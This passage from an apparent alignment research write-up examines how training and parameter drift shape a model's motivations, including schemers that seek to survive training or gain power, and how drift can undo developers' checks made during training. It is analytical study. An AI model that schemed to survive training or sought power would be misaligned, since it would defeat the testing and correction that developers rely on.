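Another approach is to predict a model's motivations from the behaviour they cause. A motivation gains influence if it leads to actions that training reinforces. A model might want reward itself, want something that requires surviving training, or have a collection of narrower drives that together earn high reward. These motivations can all produce the same behaviour in training and be reinforced equally, so reward alone cannot distinguish them.

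The prediction must then also rely on implicit priors, meaning influences on the outcome other than reward. These include what the model learned in pretraining, any bias towards simple or fast computations, and the loss of abilities that training never uses. Drift could be a mechanism behind some of these priors. For example, weight decay might gradually remove the part of a schemer that distinguishes between seeking reward and seeking power, if that part never affects its behaviour in training. More training on the same reward would not cancel such a bias, because the bias acts among solutions that earn equal reward.

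A 2026 clarification of this approach stresses that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI system's motivations. It also predicts that cultural processes will matter as AI systems accumulate memories and communicate with one another. If so, motivations could keep changing after deployment, and the solution drift reached by the end of training would be only their starting point.

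### Checks during training

The strength of drift affects when developers can usefully test a model. In the road-crossing model, suppose the adult signal has strength 0.8 and an early test finds that the light supplies 90% of the output. With the same label noise as before, the light's share falls to 50% after about 130,000 more steps, and this change is not visible in the training loss. The effect of an early intervention that raised the light's share to 90% would fade in the same way.

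If drift is strong, developers would therefore need to repeat their tests at the end of training, or limit further movement after a test, for example by lowering the learning rate. But if strong drift led to a single point, developers could learn about other runs with the same data, architecture, noise and optimiser by carefully testing one.

If drift is weak, an early test or intervention is more likely to remain valid, provided that later stages of training do not change the goal. But differences between runs would also persist. In the case of the maze agents, a developer who had tested one capable agent could not have assumed that the next, trained with a new seed, would choose the same object. Even a hundred test runs would probably have missed an outcome as rare as one in 512.
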